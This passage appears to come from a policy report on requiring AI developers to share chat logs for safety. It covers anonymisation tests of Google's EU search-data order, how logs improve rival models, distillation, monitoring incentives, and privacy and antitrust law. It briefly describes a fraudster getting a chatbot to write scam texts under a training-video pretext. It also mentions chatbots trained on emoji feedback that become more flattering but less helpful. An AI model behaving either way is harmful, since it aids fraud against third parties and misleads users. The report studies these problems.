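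Applying k-anonymity to whole searches would make the data much less useful. Lison and colleagues suggested altering rare searches instead of deleting them. Google made a similar proposal in May, which would have replaced each rare search with the closest common one. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows that the user wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that over 13 months, fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording.

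### Two tests of the final method

In November 2026 two research teams, each including a critic of the April draft, published tests of the final method on real Google searches. Sánchez's team concluded that the method does not make the data anonymous, while Stalla-Bourdillon's team found that the risk of identifying users was low enough.

Sánchez and colleagues examined six months of searches from Ireland and Spain. Google supplied the data and paid the team's expenses. In the Irish data, about 44% of the 4.9 billion records had a unique combination of words, language, region, device and day. A unique record does not necessarily identify anyone, so the team also looked for searches that might identify someone.

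They searched the Spanish data for the equivalents of "my name" and found 421,314 records. They had Google's Gemini model rank these by how rare the names were, then read the top 100. They identified about a dozen people by comparing the names and regions with public sources. When they told Gemini to look for health topics as well, the people they identified included a man who had asked whether he had anxiety. The searches and rankings cost less than $50 in total.

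The names got through because software did not recognise them as names. One reason is that most people don't use capital letters when they search. If the software treats "rob pickering" as two separate words, each word passes if enough users have included it in a search, even if few have searched for the full name.

The researchers also linked searches that the method was supposed to keep apart. Every Irish home has its own postcode, and people sometimes type it when they want directions. They found five searches for directions from the same house between March and August. A family business was registered there, which led the researchers to the owners' names, and the destinations showed where someone in the household had probably been going.

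d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, started with people instead of searches. They chose 98,501 named people in six countries, such as speakers at conferences and participants in sports events. They used public information to work out what each person might have searched for, then tried to find those searches. Google checked the suspected matches.

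They correctly identified 0.094% of the people, or about 93. Each match took an average of three hours and cost about €105, which they considered too little to deter an attacker. The overall rate was still well below 0.47%, the highest they had decided in advance to accept, although the rate in one region exceeded that limit. The limit is based on the assumption that the contracts and audits discourage most attacks, so it would be too high if recipients ignored the rules.

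These results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Finding a particular person's searches is hard, but it is much easier to find someone who has typed their own name next to a medical question. d'Entremont and colleagues measured the first risk more reliably, because Google could confirm their matches. Sánchez and colleagues confirmed theirs only from public sources, but they demonstrated the second risk, which matters more to an attacker who does not care which person he finds.

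Even a rate as low as 0.094% can affect many people. About 458 million people live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and if the rate applied to all of them, attackers could identify about 430,000. This is only a rough indication, because d'Entremont and colleagues chose people with unusually public lives and warn that their results may not apply to others.

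In September Google challenged the decision in the EU courts. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google said the decision would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The Commission maintains that Google will share only separate searches and short sessions, not anyone's search history. The findings about Irish postcodes suggest that recipients could still piece together small parts of some people's histories.

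An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision. Google said it would offer data samples from 16 November 2026, and it must start sharing the full data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission will review the rules within two years and can change them sooner if tests show they do not work.

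### Applying the method to a chat

No authority has ordered a company to use this method on chatbot conversations, but it is a natural starting point for lawmakers who want developers to share those conversations. Suppose Pickering lives in Dublin, where the European rules apply, and sends a chatbot ten messages in English from his phone. Assume the messages average 150 words, or about 800 characters, and that each word has a 1% chance of being a rare term, such as an unusual surname, a phone number or a spelling mistake.

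The table shows what each rule would do if it were the only one.

| Rule | Effect on the chat | Messages left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete searches longer than 58 characters | Deletes every message | 0 |
| Share only the first query of an AI Mode session | Deletes the other nine | 1 |
| Delete anything that contains a rare term | Deletes a message for a single rare word | About 2 |
| Require 1,000 users with the same language, region and device | Has no effect, since many people in Dublin use phones in English | 10 |
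| Link at most three searches | Separates the messages | 10, almost certainly unlinked |

The length rule alone would delete the whole conversation. Lawmakers could set a new limit based on the length of chatbot messages, but the rule on rare terms would still remove most of them. A four-word search has a 96% chance of containing no rare term (0.99⁴), while a 150-word message has a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰). The chance of all ten messages being kept is less than one in a million.

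Short messages would be more likely to pass. "Write a text message from a bank's fraud department" would pass because it has 51 characters and contains only common words. But other developers would learn very little from it, because plenty of people ask for such messages. The developers would not see the refusals or the training-video story that followed. The method might link his next message to this one if he repeated the whole request and added a few words, but few people write to a chatbot like that.

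Some private details could survive more easily than the evidence of fraud. If Pickering sent the sentence about his mother's dialysis and the rent as a separate message, it would be only 49 characters long and would pass the tests on length and rare terms. But the method would delete a scientist's question about altering an uncommon virus if too few people had searched for the virus by name.

Despite these results, the method may suit its purpose, because a rival search engine can learn a lot from millions of short, unconnected searches, even if it never sees the longest ones. A safety team, however, usually needs a few complete conversations.

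The rules may also work less well for search engines as people start writing searches the way they write to chatbots. Sánchez and colleagues estimate that about 8% of unique English searches in Ireland already exceed the 58-character limit, and they expect this to reach 13 to 15% by 2028. Raising the limit would allow more of these searches to be shared, but longer searches tend to contain more personal details.

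### What a safety duty could copy

The European order shows that a regulator can require a powerful company to share its users' behaviour with rivals, and can specify the data, recipients and price in detail. It doesn't yet show that such sharing works, because no rival has used the full dataset. If the data does help smaller companies give better search results, that will be very little evidence about whether sharing chat logs prevents fraud or violence.

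Google's first dataset shows the risk of letting developers decide for themselves what to share. They could comply with a vague duty and still supply almost nothing useful, as Google did for two years. Some of the privacy risks Google warned about were real, so a regulator could not simply dismiss a developer that cited privacy as its reason for withholding data. Someone independent would have to check the original records, as with OpenAI's redactions in the copyright case.

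Those records may be hard to access. In March 2025 the Commission asked Google for a one-week sample of Irish searches. It got proper access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a corrected sample in September. Misuse changes too quickly for a safety regulator to wait six months, so the law should give the regulator or a clearinghouse direct access from the start.

An independent body should also decide who receives the data. Under the European order, Google helps judge whether a dangerous foreign state controls a rival. The legal commentary that welcomed the decision calls this wholly inappropriate, because governments normally make such judgements and have intelligence that companies lack. It would be just as awkward for OpenAI to decide whether a Chinese developer could receive warnings about misuse.

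A safety duty could adopt several of the other conditions almost unchanged. Separate computing environments, deletion dates, audits and a ban on training general-purpose models would help stop developers from using shared conversations to improve their products. Some of the eligibility rules would need to change. A fraudster banned by one developer might turn to a new one with 5,000 users, but that company would be too small to qualify under the European rules and might be unable to afford yearly audits.

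Like the European rules on health data, the ban on identifying users would work for conversations shared to test safeguards, but not for signals about people like Pickering.

The seven-day delay hardly matters when search data is used to learn which pages people prefer, but it would be too long for a warning about a new jailbreak.

Both orders depend on Google's dominance of search. Judge Mehta acted after finding that Google had broken competition law, and the Digital Markets Act applies only to a few very large platforms. Neither provides a reason to make a small AI developer hand over its users' conversations. A general duty to share logs would need a safety justification that held for every developer it covered, including those with no market power.

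The talks about Gemini could produce a closer precedent. If the Commission decides to include more than the first message of a conversation, it will have to find a new way to anonymise long, connected exchanges, because its existing method cannot do so without deleting most of them.

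## Estimating the effect on competition between AI developers

The authorities made Google share search data to increase competition. Requiring developers to share chatbot logs would affect competition even if lawmakers cared only about safety, because the logs that reveal fraud also show developers how to improve their products. Smaller developers might catch up with the largest. But rivals might also copy the best models, and developers might put less effort into looking for misuse.

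### What logs are worth to a developer

Users tell a chatbot what they want and, often, where its answer went wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages asked for a better answer and gave some idea of what to change, while only about 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were such corrections. A developer with millions of these corrections can see which tasks its model does badly without paying anyone to test it.

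Even logs of simple feedback, such as a click on an emoji, can be useful to a developer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would get a heart emoji. About one in 1,000 answers got one. They then trained versions of the chatbot to write answers that the model scored highly. In live tests, users gave 9.7% more hearts to a moderate version and 28% more to a more aggressive one. But helpfulness fell more in the aggressive version, and Han and colleagues warn that too much of this training produces closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Logs can therefore help a developer make a chatbot more popular without making it better.

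Cursor, which makes programming assistants, can turn users' reactions into a new version of its Composer model in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and that dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai report a larger effect for Cursor's autocomplete tool. A model trained on which suggestions users accepted and rejected made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

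### How much extra data helps

The most careful measurements come from search engines. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2020 experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz ran the same searches using between 0.1% and 100% of its data on past clicks, and people rated a selection of the results without knowing where they came from. Quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data for popular searches, but was still improving at 100% for rare searches, which made up 74% of traffic.

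Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had, and would gain less from shared data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Bing's records that each doubling of Bing's data improves its results by about the same small amount. With all of Google's data, the click-through rate on searches new to Bing would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. The paper predicts almost no change in market shares, though it describes this part of the work as speculative.

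Relying on a competitor's data can also slow a company's own progress. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese technology company that used a leading search engine's suggestions to complete what its users were typing. In an experiment on 2.3 million users, the company turned those suggestions off for a randomly chosen group for 108 days. Clicks on suggestions were down 8 to 9% in the first three weeks, but only about 4% towards the end. The drop probably shrank because the company collected more data of its own once it stopped relying on the search engine.

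For chatbots, there is direct evidence that one developer's logs can improve another's model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, took 14,000 conversations that people had held with OpenAI's models and used them to train small models from other makers. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model adds a sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and calculates how much less likely each word of the old answer has become:

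score of a word = log(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it).

If the probability of the word "water" fell from 40% to 5%, its score would be log(0.05 ÷ 0.40), or about −2.1, and training would make the model less likely to add that word. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares two models' answers, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. The larger Qwen3-8B improved less, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and reached only 50.7% with randomly chosen conversations.

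The variety of users matters as well as the amount of data. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used 186,000 examples from WildChat to train reward models, which score answers for use in training other models. These did about as well as reward models trained on comparisons that people had labelled. With the same amount of data, drawing on ten times as many users gave better results. Jin and colleagues also found that training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount from ten people. This favours the largest developers, but it also means that a newcomer could gain from a small sample of a big rival's users.

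Other results are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training a model with the content of users' complaints improved its performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Jin and colleagues' model gained 23.4 points on their main test when they filtered out poor examples, but only 2.5 when they didn't. Jackson and colleagues add that a model learns most easily from conversations with its own current version, so a rival's logs should be worth less to a developer than its own. All the experiments with other makers' logs used small models, and nobody appears to have published one on a leading chatbot.

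### Two opposite predictions

Some economists expect data sharing to increase competition. Klein and colleagues describe a theory by Prüfer and Schottmüller about markets in which user data make improvements cheaper. If a small company builds a better product, the leader can copy it quickly and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small company. The leader therefore has little reason to improve either. Sharing the data would give both companies a reason to invest, and the leader would still have its own copy of the data.

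The theory seems to fit search. Public Knowledge's *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* cites a 2020 experiment in which Google made its results much worse for about three months and lost less than 1% of its revenue. The theory fits chatbots less well. At the time of the 2025 trial over Google's remedies, OpenAI had about 85% of US chatbot users and Gemini had 7%, but Gemini has grown quickly since without OpenAI's logs.

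Others expect sharing to weaken investment, because logs contain the model's answers as well as the users' questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect this kind of material from Claude. A duty to share raw logs would give it to rivals legally. A developer that expected this would have less reason to spend billions on a better model. Google has made a similar argument about its search data, warning that sharing it would have devastating effects on the company's ability to compete in AI, according to Ten Eyck's *Did the DOJ already destroy Google’s AI Advantage?*

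How much a developer gains by copying a rival's answers depends on whose model is better. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the OpenAI answers in their data, its win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, probably because many of the answers came from older, weaker models. A duty to share raw logs would therefore most disadvantage the developer with the best model, even if it was small.

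A law could require developers to delete the model's answers before sharing logs. This would prevent rivals from copying the answers, but they could still benefit from the users' messages. When Jin and colleagues replaced all of ChatGPT's answers with ones from the model they were training, their model still improved a good deal. Deletion would also remove evidence that safety teams need. Given only Rob Pickering's request for a training-video script, a team couldn't tell whether the model had refused it or written the fraudulent message.

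The studies suggest that extra user data helps most when a developer has very little, and that it may not win many customers. Experience with a product mattered more in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where a third of the Google users who accepted $10 to try Bing for two weeks kept using it afterwards. Deals that put a chatbot in front of people, such as Google's agreement to supply Gemini for Apple's Siri, may therefore affect competition more than sharing logs would. Copying is the greater danger, but only if developers share large numbers of complete conversations. The number needed may be smaller than lawmakers expect, since 14,000 conversations measurably improved a small model. Sharing signals and a few dozen redacted conversations would hardly affect competition.

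### A game of two developers

A sharing duty could also change how hard developers look for misuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers of equal size each decide whether to spend $15 million a year searching their logs. Searching saves a developer $16 million in lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. If only one searches and shares its findings, the other saves $8 million, because the findings fit its service less well. If both search and share, each saves $22 million rather than $24 million, because some findings are duplicates.

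The table shows what each developer gains after paying its costs, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Both monitor | Only one monitors | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1 each | 1 for the monitor, 0 for the other | Both monitor |
| Duty to share findings | 7 each | 1 for the monitor, 8 for the other | Only one monitors |
| Duty to share findings, with all costs split equally | 7 each | 8.5 for the monitor, 0.5 for the other | Both monitor |

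Without sharing, each developer monitors because doing so gains it $1 million whatever the other does. Under a duty to share logs, a developer whose rival monitors gains $7 million if it also monitors, but $8 million if it stops and relies on the rival's findings. One of them therefore stops, and the losses they prevent fall from $32 million to $24 million. If the developers also split the costs of monitoring, one that stops gains only $0.5 million, compared with $7 million if it continues. Both therefore monitor, and they prevent $44 million in losses.

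If monitoring costs $18 million, neither developer monitors voluntarily, because doing so would lose it $2 million. But if both monitored and shared their findings, each would be $4 million better off. A duty to share findings would not change the outcome, because neither developer would have any. As before, splitting the costs leads both to monitor.

More generally, let c be the cost of monitoring. Let v be what a developer saves from its own findings alone, r what it saves from its rival's alone, and w what it saves when both monitor and share. Without sharing, a developer monitors if v is greater than c. Under the duty to share, it keeps monitoring while its rival does only if w − r is greater than c. Because some findings are duplicates, w − r is smaller than v, so the duty causes free-riding whenever c falls between the two (here, between $14 million and $16 million). If the developers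 split all costs equally, each keeps monitoring as long as w − r is greater than c/2.

Real developers may have weaker reasons to monitor than these two, because fraud mostly harms other people. Pickering's 212 targets and their banks would bear most of the losses from his messages. A developer that attracts customers by being safer than its rivals would also lose some of that advantage by sharing what it finds. Cost-sharing needs supervision too, since a developer that pays only half its monitoring costs may overspend or count other work as monitoring. The alternative is to require a minimum level of monitoring, which an auditor would also have to check.

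### Small developers and downloadable models

Splitting the cost of monitoring equally would be unfair to a small developer. If one developer has 99 million users and another has 1 million, an equal split of a $30 million bill would charge each $15 million, while a split based on users would charge the small one $300,000. But under a split based on users, the large developer would pay for nearly all its own monitoring, so cost-sharing would hardly change its decision about whether to monitor. That may not matter much, because the large developer could not rely on such a small rival to find misuse.

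Lawyers, secure systems and audits cost about the same for large and small developers. At $2 million a year, they would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 million, but 0.01% for one that earned $20 billion. To reduce the burden on small developers, a clearinghouse could provide the software and legal forms, and small developers could report only the most serious misuse.

Small developers might also struggle to use the data they received. Han and colleagues needed 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days to train each version of their model, and then tested each version on at least a million user prompts. A start-up with the same logs as Meta might still be unable to do this.

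A specialist developer might lose its main advantage. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the company's own programming test, just behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.8% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. If every developer had to share its logs, Anthropic and OpenAI would receive Cursor's records of which edits programmers keep. The European search order avoids this problem because data flow only from Google to its rivals. But a safety duty would have to require sharing by developers of every size, since a fraudster can use any of them, so it should cover as little ordinary use as possible.

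Makers of downloadable models would have few logs to contribute, but their models could gain a lot from other developers' logs, as Qwen3-4B did. If one of them published a model trained on shared conversations, nobody could recall the copies. An exchange that required members to give as much as they received would shut these makers out, even though warnings about new attacks could help them make their next models safer.

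### An exchange run by the largest developers

Six large companies already control membership of the Frontier Model Forum's exchange. If the law required developers to use an exchange like this, its members could keep newcomers out with high fees, slow approvals or a minimum number of signals. The newcomers' models would then stay vulnerable to attacks the members knew about, and business customers might treat membership as a sign of safety.

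Members could also harm a competitor with a false report. Many start-ups build their products on larger developers' models and test several of them. If one large developer reported a start-up's accounts for suspected distillation, the start-up could lose access to all the models it depends on. An independent clearinghouse with published entry rules, fees based on revenue and a quick appeal process for business customers would reduce these risks.

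### Whether a ban on training would work

A law could forbid developers to train their chatbots on shared conversations, just as the European order forbids training general-purpose models on shared search data. But safety and product improvement are harder to separate with chats than with search data. Developers would share Pickering's conversation partly so that others could train misuse classifiers on it. Training the chatbot itself to recognise his trick would also make it safer, but it would improve the product too, because the chatbot would be better at refusing the right requests.

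Even a small breach could also matter. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 examples in which users had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, their reward model's score on a test of recognising justified refusals fell from 90% to 29%. An auditor looking only for large data transfers could miss a few hundred examples this influential.

A developer could catch a breach by planting invented conversations among the real ones it shares, each containing a made-up fact such as the name of a nonexistent product. If a rival's chatbot later repeats the fact, the rival probably trained on the shared data. If each planted conversation had a 1% chance of leaving a detectable trace, 100 of them would reveal a breach 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The clearinghouse would need to know which conversations were fake, so that nobody investigated a fraud described in one of them.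 But a rival trying to avoid detection could remove the odd names first, or use a method like Kleine Buening and colleagues', which changes how a model answers without teaching it to repeat the text.

Legal sharing would also make copying harder to notice. Anthropic detected the Chinese companies because they had to send Claude millions of questions. A rival that already had the answers from shared logs wouldn't need to ask, so it would produce no suspicious traffic.

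If detection is unreliable, penalties have to be large. A company that expected to gain $50 million from cheating, with a 10% chance of getting caught, would be deterred only by a penalty of more than $500 million. Keeping the conversations in a separate computing environment, with a record of who opened them, would raise the chance of detecting cheating. No audit would show what an engineer remembered after reading a rival's failed conversations, but an engineer who saw only a few would learn little of commercial value.

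### Letting users take their history with them

Users can already move some of their logs between companies themselves. Google introduced import tools in March 2026 to make switching easier. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* reports that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history and its memory of them, even when competitors have caught up in quality.

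Engadget's *Google Gemini now lets you import your chats and data* describes two ways to move data from another chatbot to Gemini. Users can have the old chatbot summarise its information about them, using a prompt that Gemini writes, and paste the summary into Gemini. Or they can transfer their whole chat history. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download the history from ChatGPT or Claude, which can take up to a day. After uploading the file, users can search their old conversations and continue them in Gemini, according to Google's *Make the switch*. Anthropic offers a similar import for memories.

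Under this approach, a new provider gets the logs that matter most to each customer, but only if the customer chooses to share them. It may not persuade many people to switch providers. When Allcott and colleagues asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. Import tools could have a larger effect on chatbot users, because years of conversations probably keep people with a chatbot more than habit keeps them with a search engine. Google does not appear to have published how many people use its import tools.

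Importing histories still has some of the problems of sharing. The new provider also receives any details about other people in the conversations, without those people's consent. The files also contain the old model's answers. If a million people each imported 300 conversations, Google would receive 300 million, 15 times as many as OpenAI first had to hand over in the copyright case. A law that protected imports would have to specify whether the new provider could train on them.

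User-led transfers would do almost nothing for safety, because Pickering could leave out the conversation that got him banned. But they are a better way to increase competition than a duty to share everyone's logs. A law could require every developer to offer exports in a common format, so that a small newcomer would not have to write separate software for each rival's files.

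## Fitting a duty into privacy, surveillance and antitrust law

A user who moves his own chat history to a new provider decides what to send. A safety duty cannot depend on the user's consent, because Rob Pickering would never agree to share the conversation that got him banned. The duty would therefore have to fit the privacy and surveillance laws that normally protect users' chats from disclosure, as well as antitrust law, since the companies exchanging the data are competitors.

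### What European law would require

If Pickering lives in Dublin, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers his chat, and a developer needs one of six lawful bases to share it. One is consent, but he won't give it, and nobody has asked the 212 people in his spreadsheet. Another is the developer's "legitimate interest", which must be weighed against the interests of the people in the data. The regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention as an example of such an interest.

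In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial platform generally cannot use that basis to pass information about crimes to the police, because doing so is unrelated to its business. By the same reasoning, a developer could more easily defend warning a rival about a company copying its own model than warning it about Pickering, whose victims are bank customers.

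A statute would provide a firmer basis for sharing logs, called legal obligation, but it would have to be a law of the EU or a member state. A US law requiring OpenAI to share logs with Google would not by itself make it lawful to share the chats of users in Dublin. The European law would also have to serve a public interest and be proportionate. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. A duty to share raw logs would have the same defect, so a duty limited to accounts that a reviewer had found misused would be more likely to survive a challenge.

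The GDPR's purpose limitation rule stops a company from using data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it. A law can authorise a new use if that use is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as preventing crime. The law would also have to limit recipients to the authorised purpose. Otherwise, Google could receive a conversation to prevent fraud and then use it to make Gemini more pleasant to talk to.

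Stricter rules apply to data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions. They protect Pickering's mother even if she has never used a chatbot. In the Meta case, the court added that a single sensitive item can bring a whole batch of data under these rules if the company collected everything together and could not separate it. The rules would therefore cover almost every large collection of chats. There is an exception for "substantial public interest", but it requires a law with specific safeguards, so developers would do better to delete details such as the dialysis before sharing anything.

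The GDPR also restricts data about criminal offences. Companies may handle such data only under official control or where a law with appropriate safeguards allows it. British law, which largely copies the GDPR, explicitly includes alleged offences, while EU countries differ on how far the rule covers mere suspicion. The rule causes the most trouble for signals because they consist almost entirely of an accusation, even though they contain the least of a conversation.

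A European law that tried to meet these requirements might include a clause like this:

> A developer that closes an account after a person has confirmed serious fraud shall send the clearinghouse hashes of the account's phone and payment details and the type of fraud. Recipients may use them only to check their own records and shall delete them within 12 months.

The clause creates the legal obligation, names the purpose and leaves out health data. It also requires human review, which matters because the GDPR restricts automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. A misuse score that led four other developers to refuse Pickering an account would look very similar to that credit score. The law would still need rules on notifying him, correcting mistakes and sending data outside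 Europe.

The EU has written comparable rules for banks. From July 2027, its new anti-money-laundering regulation will let them exchange information about risky customers in supervised partnerships. A bank will have to assess another bank's information before acting on it against a customer.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the messages' contents, with some exceptions. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind. Courts do not appear to have settled whether it covers chatbots.

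The Act protects messages on services that let people communicate, but lets the intended recipient disclose them. Pickering writes to the chatbot itself, so the developer may count as the recipient. The Act also protects data that a company stores or processes for a customer, but only if the company isn't allowed to look at the contents for any other purpose. A developer that reserves the right to train on chats arguably fails that condition. Business customers whose contracts forbid training would have a stronger claim to protection than Pickering.

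If the Act applies, it treats account details and conversations differently. A company may give customer records, such as an IP address or a payment hash, to anyone except the government. A message's contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", which could cover even the line "bank-impersonation texts, uploaded contact list". The developer could then send the part of the signal that identifies Pickering, but would need an exception to describe what he had done.

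Consent is the broadest exception, and one party's consent is enough, so the 212 strangers would have no say. Companies usually claim consent through their privacy policies, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. Another exception lets a provider protect its own rights or property, which would suit cases of distillation better than fraud against a bank's customers.

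The exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury covers disclosure to the government. OpenAI could have used it to send the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages to the police if it had believed there was such an emergency, but not to send them to Google. Congress could remove these doubts by adding an exception for safety exchanges, but a state could not, because federal law would override a conflicting state statute.

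### Why a duty to search is riskier than a duty to report

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a company that reads its users' chats for its own reasons. But if the law requires the company to read them, a court may treat it as an agent of the government, and a search without a warrant could then be unconstitutional. A badly written duty could therefore help a defendant like Pickering get the evidence excluded.

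The closest precedent concerns child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they discover it, but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a man convicted of child sexual exploitation offences argued that this law made Yahoo and Facebook government agents. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. As de Mello Barreto quotes the decision, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because companies remain "free to choose not to search their users' data". Yahoo had begun investigating after a money-transfer company warned it about suspicious accounts. A sharing duty would make this kind of private tip compulsory.

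This creates a problem for the duties considered so far because, as de Mello Barreto points out, some companies that must report only what they discover may decide not to look. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook pages, but it cannot search private WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. AI developers could similarly move models onto users' devices, or develop encryption that lets a model process prompts that the company cannot read. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would discourage this, but it would also remove the freedom not to search that the court relied on in *Rosenow*.

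The Fourth Amendment can apply to private searches that the government encourages but does not require. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered rules that required railways to give workers some drug tests and allowed them to give others. It held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and had made clear that it wanted the results. A liability shield for developers that monitored chats and passed their findings to the authorities could raise the same Fourth Amendment issue.

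The government still won, because the Court found the tests a reasonable way to keep trains safe. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a public hospital that had tested pregnant patients for cocaine and given the results to the police without their consent. A monitoring duty would therefore be easier to defend if developers used the results to protect their services and the police needed a warrant to see them. Reading private conversations would still be much more intrusive than testing a train driver after a crash.

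The law could instead make developers keep records. De Mello Barreto compares this with the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. That Act made banks keep customer records and report large transactions, but the government still needed legal process to get the records. Chats may deserve stronger protection than bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for records of a phone's past locations because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them. Chats can reveal even more, although people choose to type them.

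Creating a clearinghouse by statute would not necessarily avoid the problem. In 2016 another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Ackerman*, treated the non-profit that receives reports of child abuse material as a government entity, partly because Congress had given it special duties and powers. AOL's software had flagged one image in an email as a match, and the non-profit then opened the email and other attachments without a warrant. A clearinghouse for AI developers would face less legal risk if it looked only at what a developer's own reviewer had already read.

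### The case against bulk access

The EFF argues that chat logs deserve the same constitutional protection as letters and emails, so the police should need a warrant that is based on probable cause and describes what they are looking for. It particularly objects to "reverse" searches, in which the police start with a phrase or place instead of a suspect. A keyword warrant, for example, can require a search engine to identify everyone who searched for a politician's name.

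Its argument concerns government demands, but it applies strongly to a shared pool, because the EFF expects police and private litigants to seek any large store of user data. If a clearinghouse held the raw logs of six developers, one order could require it to search the conversations of all six companies' users for "how to get abortion pills". Google eventually changed its systems to make supplying location data in bulk technically difficult. A duty to pool conversations would do the opposite by creating a new store of data that someone would have to defend.

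Supporters of more reporting can accept nearly all of this and still want a narrow duty. De Mello Barreto suggests that automated systems could look only for listed catastrophic dangers, such as attempts to build biological weapons. The law could ban bulk transfers of unflagged conversations, set deletion dates and stop the police from using the data to investigate lesser crimes. Users could sue over improper access. Companies now decide what to disclose by interpreting their own policies and the emergency exception, and they may hand over too much when officials ask. Clear limits could therefore give users more privacy than they have today.

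That is a good answer for signals and a few reviewed conversations, but it would not justify a pool of raw logs. Deletion dates and limits on police use also protect people only as long as lawmakers keep them. A later legislature could add drug offences or immigration to the permitted uses, and the search system would already exist.

### Trade secrets and compensation

Developers could object that logs contain trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. OpenAI could not easily claim Pickering's own words as its secret, but it would have a better claim to its system instructions, its classifier settings and perhaps the collection as a whole.

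The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had given test data on its pesticides to a regulator, which could use the data to assess rivals' products. The Court said this could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not if Monsanto had known the rules and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products. Under the later rules, a rival that relied on such data often had to pay for it.

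Lawmakers could reduce the risk by covering only logs created after a duty took effect. The comparison with Monsanto would still be imperfect, because AI developers do not generally need a federal licence to offer a chatbot. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' secret ingredient lists, and rejected the argument that the companies had agreed to publication by selling cigarettes there. A hash of a banned customer's card number has little commercial value, so developers could claim much less compensation for sharing signals than for sharing raw logs.

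### When competitors may exchange information

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but courts worry when it helps companies coordinate prices or output. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had told each other what they charged particular customers. They had not agreed on a price, but the exchange had tended to stabilise prices.

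Under antitrust law, exchanging recent, detailed and private information about prices, costs, customers or future plans raises the most suspicion. Until 2023, US agencies generally tolerated some exchanges of price and cost data if an independent party ran the survey, the data were over three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any statistic. Safety exchanges can use an independent party, but a jailbreak warning is nearly useless after three months. Raw logs could also reveal how much a business customer uses a model and what it plans to build, far more than a signal about a banned account would reveal.

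An older case, *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), supports sharing signals. The Supreme Court allowed cement companies to exchange contract details so that builders could not trick them into supplying more cheap cement than a job needed. The companies also shared information about customers who had not paid, but each decided for itself how to treat them. AI developers could likewise share facts about Pickering and then decide separately whether to ban him.

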